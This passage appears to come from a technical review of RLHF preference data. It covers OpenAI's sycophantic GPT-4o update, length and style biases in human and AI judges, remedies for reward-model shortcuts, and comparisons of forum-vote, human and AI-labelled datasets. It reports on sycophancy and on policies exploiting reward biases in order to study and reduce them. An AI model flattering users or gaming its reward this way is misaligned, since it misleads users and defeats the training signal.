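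OpenAI's checks before the launch also missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI launched it largely for that reason. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If clicks had helped cause the problem, a trial that relied partly on them was poorly suited to finding it.

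Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change may help only a little, because people who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied for a long time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use sycophantic models again.

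### AI judges

AI judges share some of these biases. As noted earlier, GPT-4 favoured long answers and its own writing, and its judgments could change with the order of the answers.

If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, position bias harms a policy less than a judge's preference for length or for its own style. A policy can't learn to put its answer first, so position bias mostly adds noise. Suppose a judge chooses whichever answer comes first in a quarter of cases and picks the better answer 90% of the time in the rest. Then 80% of its labels are right, and the score gap that the reward model learns is 1.4, instead of the 2.2 it would be without position bias. A preference for length or style concerns the text itself, so the reward model can learn it, and the policy can then write to suit it.

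Replacing the judge with an automatic rule doesn't remove the bias toward longer answers. In RLCD, where the instructions given to a model determined the labels, longer answers won more often than in the two datasets with human labels.

Developers often give an AI judge a rubric, and its wording can introduce an unintended bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value they wrote a second rubric favouring its opposite. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the 40 rubrics, using GRPO and an AI judge, and counted how often the trained model agreed with users when it should not have.

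After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The average gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might well have widened it further.

This shows that a rubric's wording can affect a policy's behaviour, but not how often that happens by accident, because the researchers searched for values likely to cause sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random instead, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so most of the sycophancy did not come from the rubrics.

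### What reduces these biases

The simplest way to discourage long answers is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. On RLCD, answers became shorter, but the simulated annotators preferred the answers from ordinary PPO.

Changing the pairs worked better in some cases. The team removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing, and on RLCD the reward model favoured longer answers almost as much as before. The team also tried adding pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. This made the reward models rely less on length without reducing their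 accuracy, but it produced a worse policy on RLCD. None of the remedies worked on all three datasets, and all the models were small and from 2023.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* takes a more direct approach by adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. The reward model then trains on examples where favoring that feature gives the wrong result. Developers can do this for any feature that they think of in advance and can add to an answer.

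#### Separate ratings and written guidelines

Hosking and colleagues found that asking annotators to rate accuracy separately from overall quality only partly stops style from influencing the label. When annotators were shown answers that belonged to a different question, they reported more factual errors, even though being off-topic does not make an answer's claims less true. A poor general impression apparently affected their other ratings. A confident tone also affected ratings of accuracy. The researchers suggest that precise instructions and trained annotators might reduce the problem. Annotators also need time and sources to check facts.

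Written instructions can also help a reward model. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The Claude 2 reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. In the rubric experiment, however, rubrics favouring the opposite values reduced inappropriate agreement by only 1 point compared with the neutral rubric. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, so a written rule does little unless the rewards and pre-launch tests reflect it.

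#### Removing shortcuts from the reward model

Some newer methods change how the reward model learns. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, deal with several shortcuts at once. A developer first lists features that should not determine the score, such as length, tone or sycophancy, and measures each with a simple rule or an AI judge. The loss then becomes

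$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}} - \lambda_1 K)}\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

Φⱼ is the value of feature j, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two additions. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. When two answers are alike in length and tone, the reward model must therefore separate their scores by a wider margin. This gives extra weight to pairs where only the content can explain the choice. The last term penalises any correlation between the scores and the listed features.

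Ye and colleagues report that this method made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of preference data and made policies less dependent on shortcuts. But a feature is sometimes a real sign of quality. If thorough answers are both longer and better, removing all correlation with length also removes some of what the judges rightly valued.

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with a false belief. In the notation used above, it is

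$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

The formula gives 0.39 for the length example, which exactly cancels the long answer's advantage. In the example with a few high-scoring agreeable answers, it gives 0.27, even though agreeing answers scored lower on average. Using the penalty requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief and detecting agreement reliably. A policy might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The team proved that the penalty is the smallest possible but did not train a model with it. They note that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a similar signal during best-of-N sampling.

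*One Bias After Another* reports a correction to how reward models score expressions of doubt, which worked on every reward model tested. The corrected models were more accurate when the right answer contained a caveat. They also favoured caveats more overall, but the strength of this preference depended on how uncertain the model was, which is closer to what a developer would want than a fixed bonus for hedging.

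Low rates of inappropriate agreement are achievable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models already in use, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement, and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the test compared finished models, it can't show which part of their training caused the differences in rates. The average rate was 34.2% with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% with those who seemed open to it.

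Better training labels also don't determine how a model behaves when it has information about the user. In the study, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

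## Whether one source of preference data can replace another

A developer who replaces contractors' labels with forum votes, or votes with AI feedback, may want the new labels to train a reward model that picks the better answer just as often, or a policy that behaves the same way. The developer may also want only to reduce the number of labels needed from the old source, as forum votes did in preference model pretraining. A source can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so a claim that AI labels "match" human ones means little without knowing what the researchers measured.

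### One model trained on fourteen datasets

The broadest test of behaviour is from 2024. Ivison and colleagues took Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had already gone through SFT, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested each copy on 11 benchmarks in six categories. For some of the datasets, the table shows scores in four of the categories and the average over all six.

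| Dataset | Judges | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Forum voters | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Forum voters | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Website visitors | 20,465 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
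| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Website visitors | 34,269 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

On average, training on SHP-2 gave almost no improvement, while Stack Exchange votes helped about as much as the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers. These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. Training on Stack Exchange votes raised truthfulness by 10.8 points but lowered coding by 5.5, even though the network is best known for programming questions. SHP-2 had a similar but weaker effect. Both raised TruthfulQA scores, whereas KARMA's Reddit reward had mostly lowered them, so training on forum votes does not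 always make a model less truthful.

Training on Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes made the model much better at following instructions but cut its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that visitors generally prefer more toxic answers. However, the safety score averages a test for hateful text with a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones that sound similar. Visitors who dislike refusals could have lowered the second part even if they didn't prefer toxic answers.

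Preference data of every kind mostly affected how the model answered, and no dataset changed its factual knowledge scores by more than a point.

#### The same datasets at equal size

The forum datasets were also the largest, which makes them look better than they would at equal size. To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback.

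| Dataset | Truthfulness, larger set (DPO) | Truthfulness, 60,908 pairs (DPO) | Average, 60,908 pairs (DPO) | Average, 60,908 pairs (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 67.4 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 65.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 68.2 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | – | 69.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Stack Exchange's truthfulness gain disappeared. HH-RLHF kept about a third of its gain, and Nectar kept nearly all of its gain with a third of the pairs. So votes could produce roughly the same truthfulness as GPT-4's labels, but only with several times as many of them. Votes may still be worth using, because they cost almost nothing.

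The datasets ranked in the same order with PPO as with DPO, but PPO didn't harm coding. With the smaller Stack Exchange set, the coding score was 42.4 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO, which is slightly above the starting point. The votes alone therefore can't explain why DPO made the model worse at programming. A likelier cause is that DPO adjusts the probabilities of text that forum members wrote, while PPO trains on answers the policy generates.

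#### What changes along with the judge

These results don't show that GPT-4 judges answers better than Stack Exchange voters do, because UltraFeedback also has different prompts, answers written by models instead of people, and ratings instead of vote totals. Equalising the number of pairs and repeating the test with PPO accounts for dataset size and training algorithm, but doesn't separate the effects of the other differences.

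Ivison and colleagues varied some of these factors within UltraFeedback. The quality of the models that wrote the answers hardly mattered, as three sets of 10,000 pairs with answers from strong, middling and weak models led to average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. The choice of prompts mattered more. Two subsets of about 20,000 pairs, one with prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations and the other with prompts from a collection of standard language tasks, led to safety scores 3.8 points apart. Changing only the form of the label had a modest effect. Averaging GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities led to an average score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using its single overall rating.

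AlpacaFarm, a project that published preferences from both people and GPT-4, comes closer to changing only the judge, though its GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. The human labels gave an average of 56.2 and the GPT-4 labels 56.9, a much smaller gap than the one between Stack Exchange and UltraFeedback.

Human labels also differ greatly. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs, derived from annotators' ratings of separate qualities, did as well on average as 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

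### When someone else wrote the answers

DPO is supposed to make better answers more probable than worse ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked whether trained models rank answers this way. Most of the open models they tested, trained with DPO or RLHF, gave the better answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP.

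They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked the training pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. When the model performed best on held-out data, fewer than 10% of those pairs had switched to the right order. The loss kept falling mainly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

The reason is visible in the DPO loss. Let c be the logarithm of how many times more probable the worse answer is than the better one under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once

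$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} \le \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta c}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model makes the worse answer 22,000 times as probable, so that c is 10. The loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the order changes. For two answers of 200 tokens, a difference of only 5% per token produces a factor of about 22,000. With a difference of 25% per token, the loss would have to fall to about 0.01, far lower than training normally reaches on a difficult pair.

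This result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a policy can appear to misrank a pair just because the better answer is longer. On AlpacaFarm, four well-known models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, and 53% to 54% after a correction for length. DPO also rewards change relative to the reference model, so a policy can shift probability toward the better answer and still rank the worse one higher. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

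For borrowed data, the result means that how easily a model learns the preferences depends on the reference model. A model that assigns very low probability to popular forum answers will need far more training to rank them first than a model that might have generated them, and it may be nearly unable to learn from those votes.

More training on borrowed pairs can make a policy's own answers worse, even as the policy gets better at ranking answers from other sources. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the policy's win rate rose together early in training. Later, as the policy moved away from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

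#### Tests of on-policy data

On-policy data avoids the mismatch because the policy, or a close version of it, writes both answers. In a controlled run by Anthropic in 2022, fresher comparisons produced a better assistant from the same number of labels, which was early evidence that on-policy data helps.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried using an AI judge more directly to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one policy in the usual way, with a reward model fitted to the judge's labels on older answers. They trained another without a reward model, using the same judge to score each new answer from 1 to 10. People preferred the second policy's summaries to the first's 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. The gain may come partly from removing the reward model, which copies the judge imperfectly, and partly from judging the policy's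 current answers instead of older ones.

A developer can also choose which of the policy's answers to label. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes a method that picks which new answers to compare. On the same summarising task, with a fixed preference oracle as the judge, it needed fewer comparisons than XPO and APL, two other methods that collect labels during training.

On-policy data helps but isn't required, since Geng and colleagues improved a model with pairs that weaker models had written. Forum pairs are harder to learn from because the answers also differ in their jokes, their timing and how well they suit the forum's tastes.

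### Comparisons with newer models

Most of the datasets from the 2024 comparison are still in use, but the models are better and the ranking has changed. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 model and a Qwen 2.5 model with DPO on five open datasets, using the same training settings. The overall score covers 14 benchmarks, including HumanEval, which tests coding, and ARC-Challenge, which tests hard school science questions.

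| Dataset | Overall, Llama | Overall, Qwen | HumanEval, Llama | HumanEval, Qwen | ARC-Challenge, Llama | ARC-Challenge, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 72.7 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 80.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 78.7 | 56.9 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 76.1 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 76.3 | 54.5 | 59.6 |
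| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 70.7 | 84.5 | 45.1 | 59.6 |

UltraFeedback, the winner in 2024, came third on both models. TuluDPO, from the Tülu 3 project, came first, probably in part because it covers a wider range of tasks. Code pairs raised HumanEval scores by about 12 points on both models, but they lowered the Llama model's score on science questions by 10 points and left the Qwen model's unchanged. Whether one dataset can replace another therefore depends partly on the starting model.

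Djuhera and colleagues also had an independent reward model score every pair. In four of the five datasets, its scores matched the labels only 70% to 80% of the time. Agreement was higher for code pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. The team then built a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets, using the reward model's scores, the quality of the prompts and the type of task. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on key benchmarks.

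When a label conflicts with the reward model's scores, the label may still be right, since the reward model makes mistakes too. Filtering this way also trains the policy partly on the reward model's scores, the same problem that affected the Qwen team's filtered Quora votes. But combining the two kinds of filter worked better than using either alone, so UltraMix's advantage is unlikely to come only from copying the reward model.

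#### SHP against AI-labeled data

None of those five datasets contains forum votes from SHP, but Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used SHP alongside three automatically labelled datasets in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on each dataset and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with DPO. The win rates are length-corrected and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a policy's answers with reference answers. Before DPO, the policy's win rate was 2.6%.

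| Dataset | Pairs | Reward model accuracy (RewardBench) | Accuracy on reasoning | Policy win rate | Win rate with a random 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.1 | 56.2 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.9 | 70.6 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 18.1 | 19.6 |

SHP was clearly the weakest dataset for training a reward model, and on reasoning the resulting model did not score far above guessing. Reward models trained on the different datasets differed by 8 points, but policies trained on them, including SHP, differed by only 0.9 points.

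This is the best result for Reddit votes in any of these comparisons, but AlpacaEval measures only how highly GPT-4o rates a chatbot's answers. It would not reveal the changes in coding and safety that separated the datasets in 2024. Also, every dataset raised the win rate to between 16 and 20, even a random tenth of SHP, so most of the improvement may come from something nearly any preference data can teach, such as writing fuller answers. Qi and colleagues could have tested this by training on SHP with shuffled labels.

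### Why reward model accuracy is a poor guide

Other experiments have found the same weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy it trains. Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on about 260,000 pairs from six sources, including Stack Exchange. The mixture raised RewardBench accuracy from 61.0% to 79.8%, but the average score of the policies trained with PPO fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

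A larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, did slightly better. When it was trained on UltraFeedback alone, the policy scored 62.8, mostly through a gain in mathematics. Adding the other five sources to the reward model's training data brought the policy's score back down to 61.8. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy Stack Exchange pairs hurt the larger reward model on code, because it had more capacity to fit them.

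*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 leading open reward models and found that the rise in RewardBench scores from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently carry over to newer tests. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Equal accuracy on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one source of preference data can replace another, and a gap in accuracy does not rule it out.

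### Human and AI labels on the same answers

To compare judges fairly, researchers need to keep the prompts and answers the same and change only the labels. Lee and colleagues did this at Google in 2023, using OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained one set of reward models on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs.

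Each AI label was a probability. The judge read both answers, wrote out its reasoning in some versions, and then had to name the better one as "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues recorded the probability of each token, repeated the question with the answers in the opposite order, and averaged the two results. An answer given 0.9 when it came first and 0.5 when it came second was labeled 0.7. Averaging reduces position bias, and using probabilities keeps some information about the judge's confidence.

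They trained small PaLM 2 policies with each reward model and asked people to rank or rate the results.

| Measure | Labels | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy on human labels | Human | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| | AI | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Policy's win rate against SFT | Human | 73% | 64% | – |
| | AI | 71% | 63% | – |
| Answers rated harmless (SFT: 64%) | Human | – | – | 76% |
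| | AI | – | – | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, by up to 8 percentage points. People nevertheless chose the AI-label policy over the human-label one about half the time, at 50% for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, or 47% and 50% after a correction for length. On harmlessness, AI labels produced the better policy.

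Part of the accuracy gap arose because the reward models trained on human labels were tested on more labels from the same pool of annotators, so learning those annotators' habits raised their accuracy. Learning those habits may not improve a policy's ratings from other people.

In one case, the less accurate reward model led to the better policy. A simple prompt for the AI judge led to a reward model with 77.9% accuracy on summaries, and a more detailed prompt led to one with 74.2%, though the detailed prompt's labels had agreed with people more often. This case compared only two policies.

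The two policies were equally popular, but Lee and colleagues noticed differences in their summaries. The human-label policy sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the AI-label policy wrote more run-on sentences. When people scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant. The team did not test coding or knowledge, where different datasets might have led to different results.

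#### Changing the judge did not rescue Reddit comments

Lee and colleagues also tried SHP. After they corrected for length, neither the policy trained on Reddit's votes nor the one trained on AI labels was meaningfully better than the SFT model.

Replacing the voters didn't help, which suggests that bad voting isn't the only trouble with SHP, though their paper mentions this only briefly. The comments themselves are a more likely obstacle, either because they are unlike anything the policy would write or because choosing between two Reddit comments teaches little about being a good assistant. Qi and colleagues did get an improvement from SHP, using DPO, a newer model and GPT-4o as the judge, so SHP can still help in some setups.

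#### Cost, size and mixing

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Larger models' labels matched human preferences more often, with agreement on 78.0% of summaries for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for the next size down and 62.7% for the smallest. In 56% of pairs, the smallest model chose the same position even when the answers were swapped. A policy trained on its labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on the largest model's labels.

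Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, which was not a significant difference. Pooling the labels treats a cheap, slightly biased AI label as equal to a careful human one. Liu, Shi and Sun describe statistical work from 2026 that instead uses a small amount of good human data to correct a large number of biased AI labels, with proofs of when this recovers people's actual preferences.

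AI judges are much better now than in the days of PaLM 2. Lambert notes that developers now also use the methods that first replaced human comparisons to produce rubric-based rewards in areas where no program can check the answer. A repeat of the 2023 experiment with a current judge would probably favour AI labels on summaries more than the original did. The result is harder to predict for tasks where people disagree for good reasons.

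### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Developers can also let an AI judge label most pairs and save people for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed a way to find the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong:

1. The AI judge labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The researchers sort the same pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
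3. They keep the labels with strong agreement. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, they reverse the label without asking anyone. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between.
4. A new reward model trains on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

The method works because a reward model learns the patterns that hold across most of the labels. If the judge usually prefers accurate summaries but mislabels a few, those labels will conflict with the pattern. On HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summaries, Xu and colleagues matched the quality of fully human labels with only 6% to 7% as many human labels. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected data outperformed those trained on the fully human labels.

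People are less likely to catch the AI judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge always favours longer answers, the reward model will learn to do the same and agree strongly with the biased labels, so people will rarely see those pairs. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the pairs with strong agreement. This check should reveal a judge that has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a slight preference for length, and policy training amplifies slight preferences.

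*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines people and models on a much larger scale. Its team gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs under detailed rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team then trained a reward model and, for each human-checked pair it got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs. When the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.75, they retrieved only two.

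Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. In the second stage, they used two reward models, the best so far and one trained only on human-checked pairs, to sort through the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the team's comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the smaller model scored 70.6 and the larger one 64.2. The team reports that results got worse when it removed either the human checks or the human examples. The process still needed human labels, but each one influenced many AI labels.

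### How many labels are enough?

If a tenth of a dataset works as well as the whole, the number of labels is a poor guide to how much of one source can replace another. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), working at Apple and Stanford, proposed three measures for comparing datasets more fairly. They studied HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

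#### Size

Shen and colleagues measure the effect of dataset size as the gain in accuracy each time the data doubles. On new pairs from the same dataset, models trained on SafeRLHF gained the most, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling, and larger models gained less than small ones. On RewardBench, more data often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They conclude that relevance to the task matters more than size, and suggest that dataset publishers report how much training on the full dataset improves results over training on a random 10% to 25% of it.

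#### Label noise

To measure resistance to noise, they reversed a share of the labels at random. With 30% reversed, most reward models kept about 90% or more of their best accuracy. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, which kept 78.9%. These percentages overstate how well the models resist noise, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 78.9% of it means falling to about 55%.

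Random errors in preference data mainly make a reward model less confident, as position bias in an AI judge does. In Shen and colleagues' models, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Accuracy on pairs doesn't measure this change, but a policy trained with the same KL penalty would move less towards the preferred answers.

A few accidental votes in forum data should do little harm. But early comments and good stories attract extra votes, and more data does not average out this bias because it is not random.

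#### Similarity between the answers

Their third measure is how much the two answers in a pair differ. The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how close the two lists were. HH-RLHF had many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, as expected when models from the same family write both answers. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

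*REAL* (2024) reports more favourable results for dissimilar pairs, which it selected from SHP-2 and HH-RLHF on the theory that people make fewer mistakes when the answers are clearly different. It reports better-aligned policies and a saving of up to 65% of annotators' work. The two results may be compatible, because avoiding wrong labels saves human effort even if a large model gains nothing extra from the contrast.

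Qi and colleagues selected almost the opposite kind of pair. They scored both answers with an existing DPO-trained model and kept the 10% of pairs in which the better answer's score was ahead by the least. On SHP, training on this tenth gave a reward model with 70.6% accuracy and a policy with a win rate of 17.9, practically the same as training on the full dataset. A random tenth gave slightly lower results, 68.8% and 16.6.

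Qi and colleagues' rule ranks pairs by the lead itself, which can be negative, so it first selects pairs where the scoring model gives a higher score to the answer that voters rejected. Djuhera and colleagues would treat these pairs as suspect, and the Qwen team's reward models did very badly after training on such pairs. Qi and colleagues' success is therefore hard to explain if many of their selected pairs had negative leads. A developer with a limited labeling budget would benefit from comparing any selection rule with a random sample of the same size, since on SHP such a sample was nearly as good as all 385,000 pairs.
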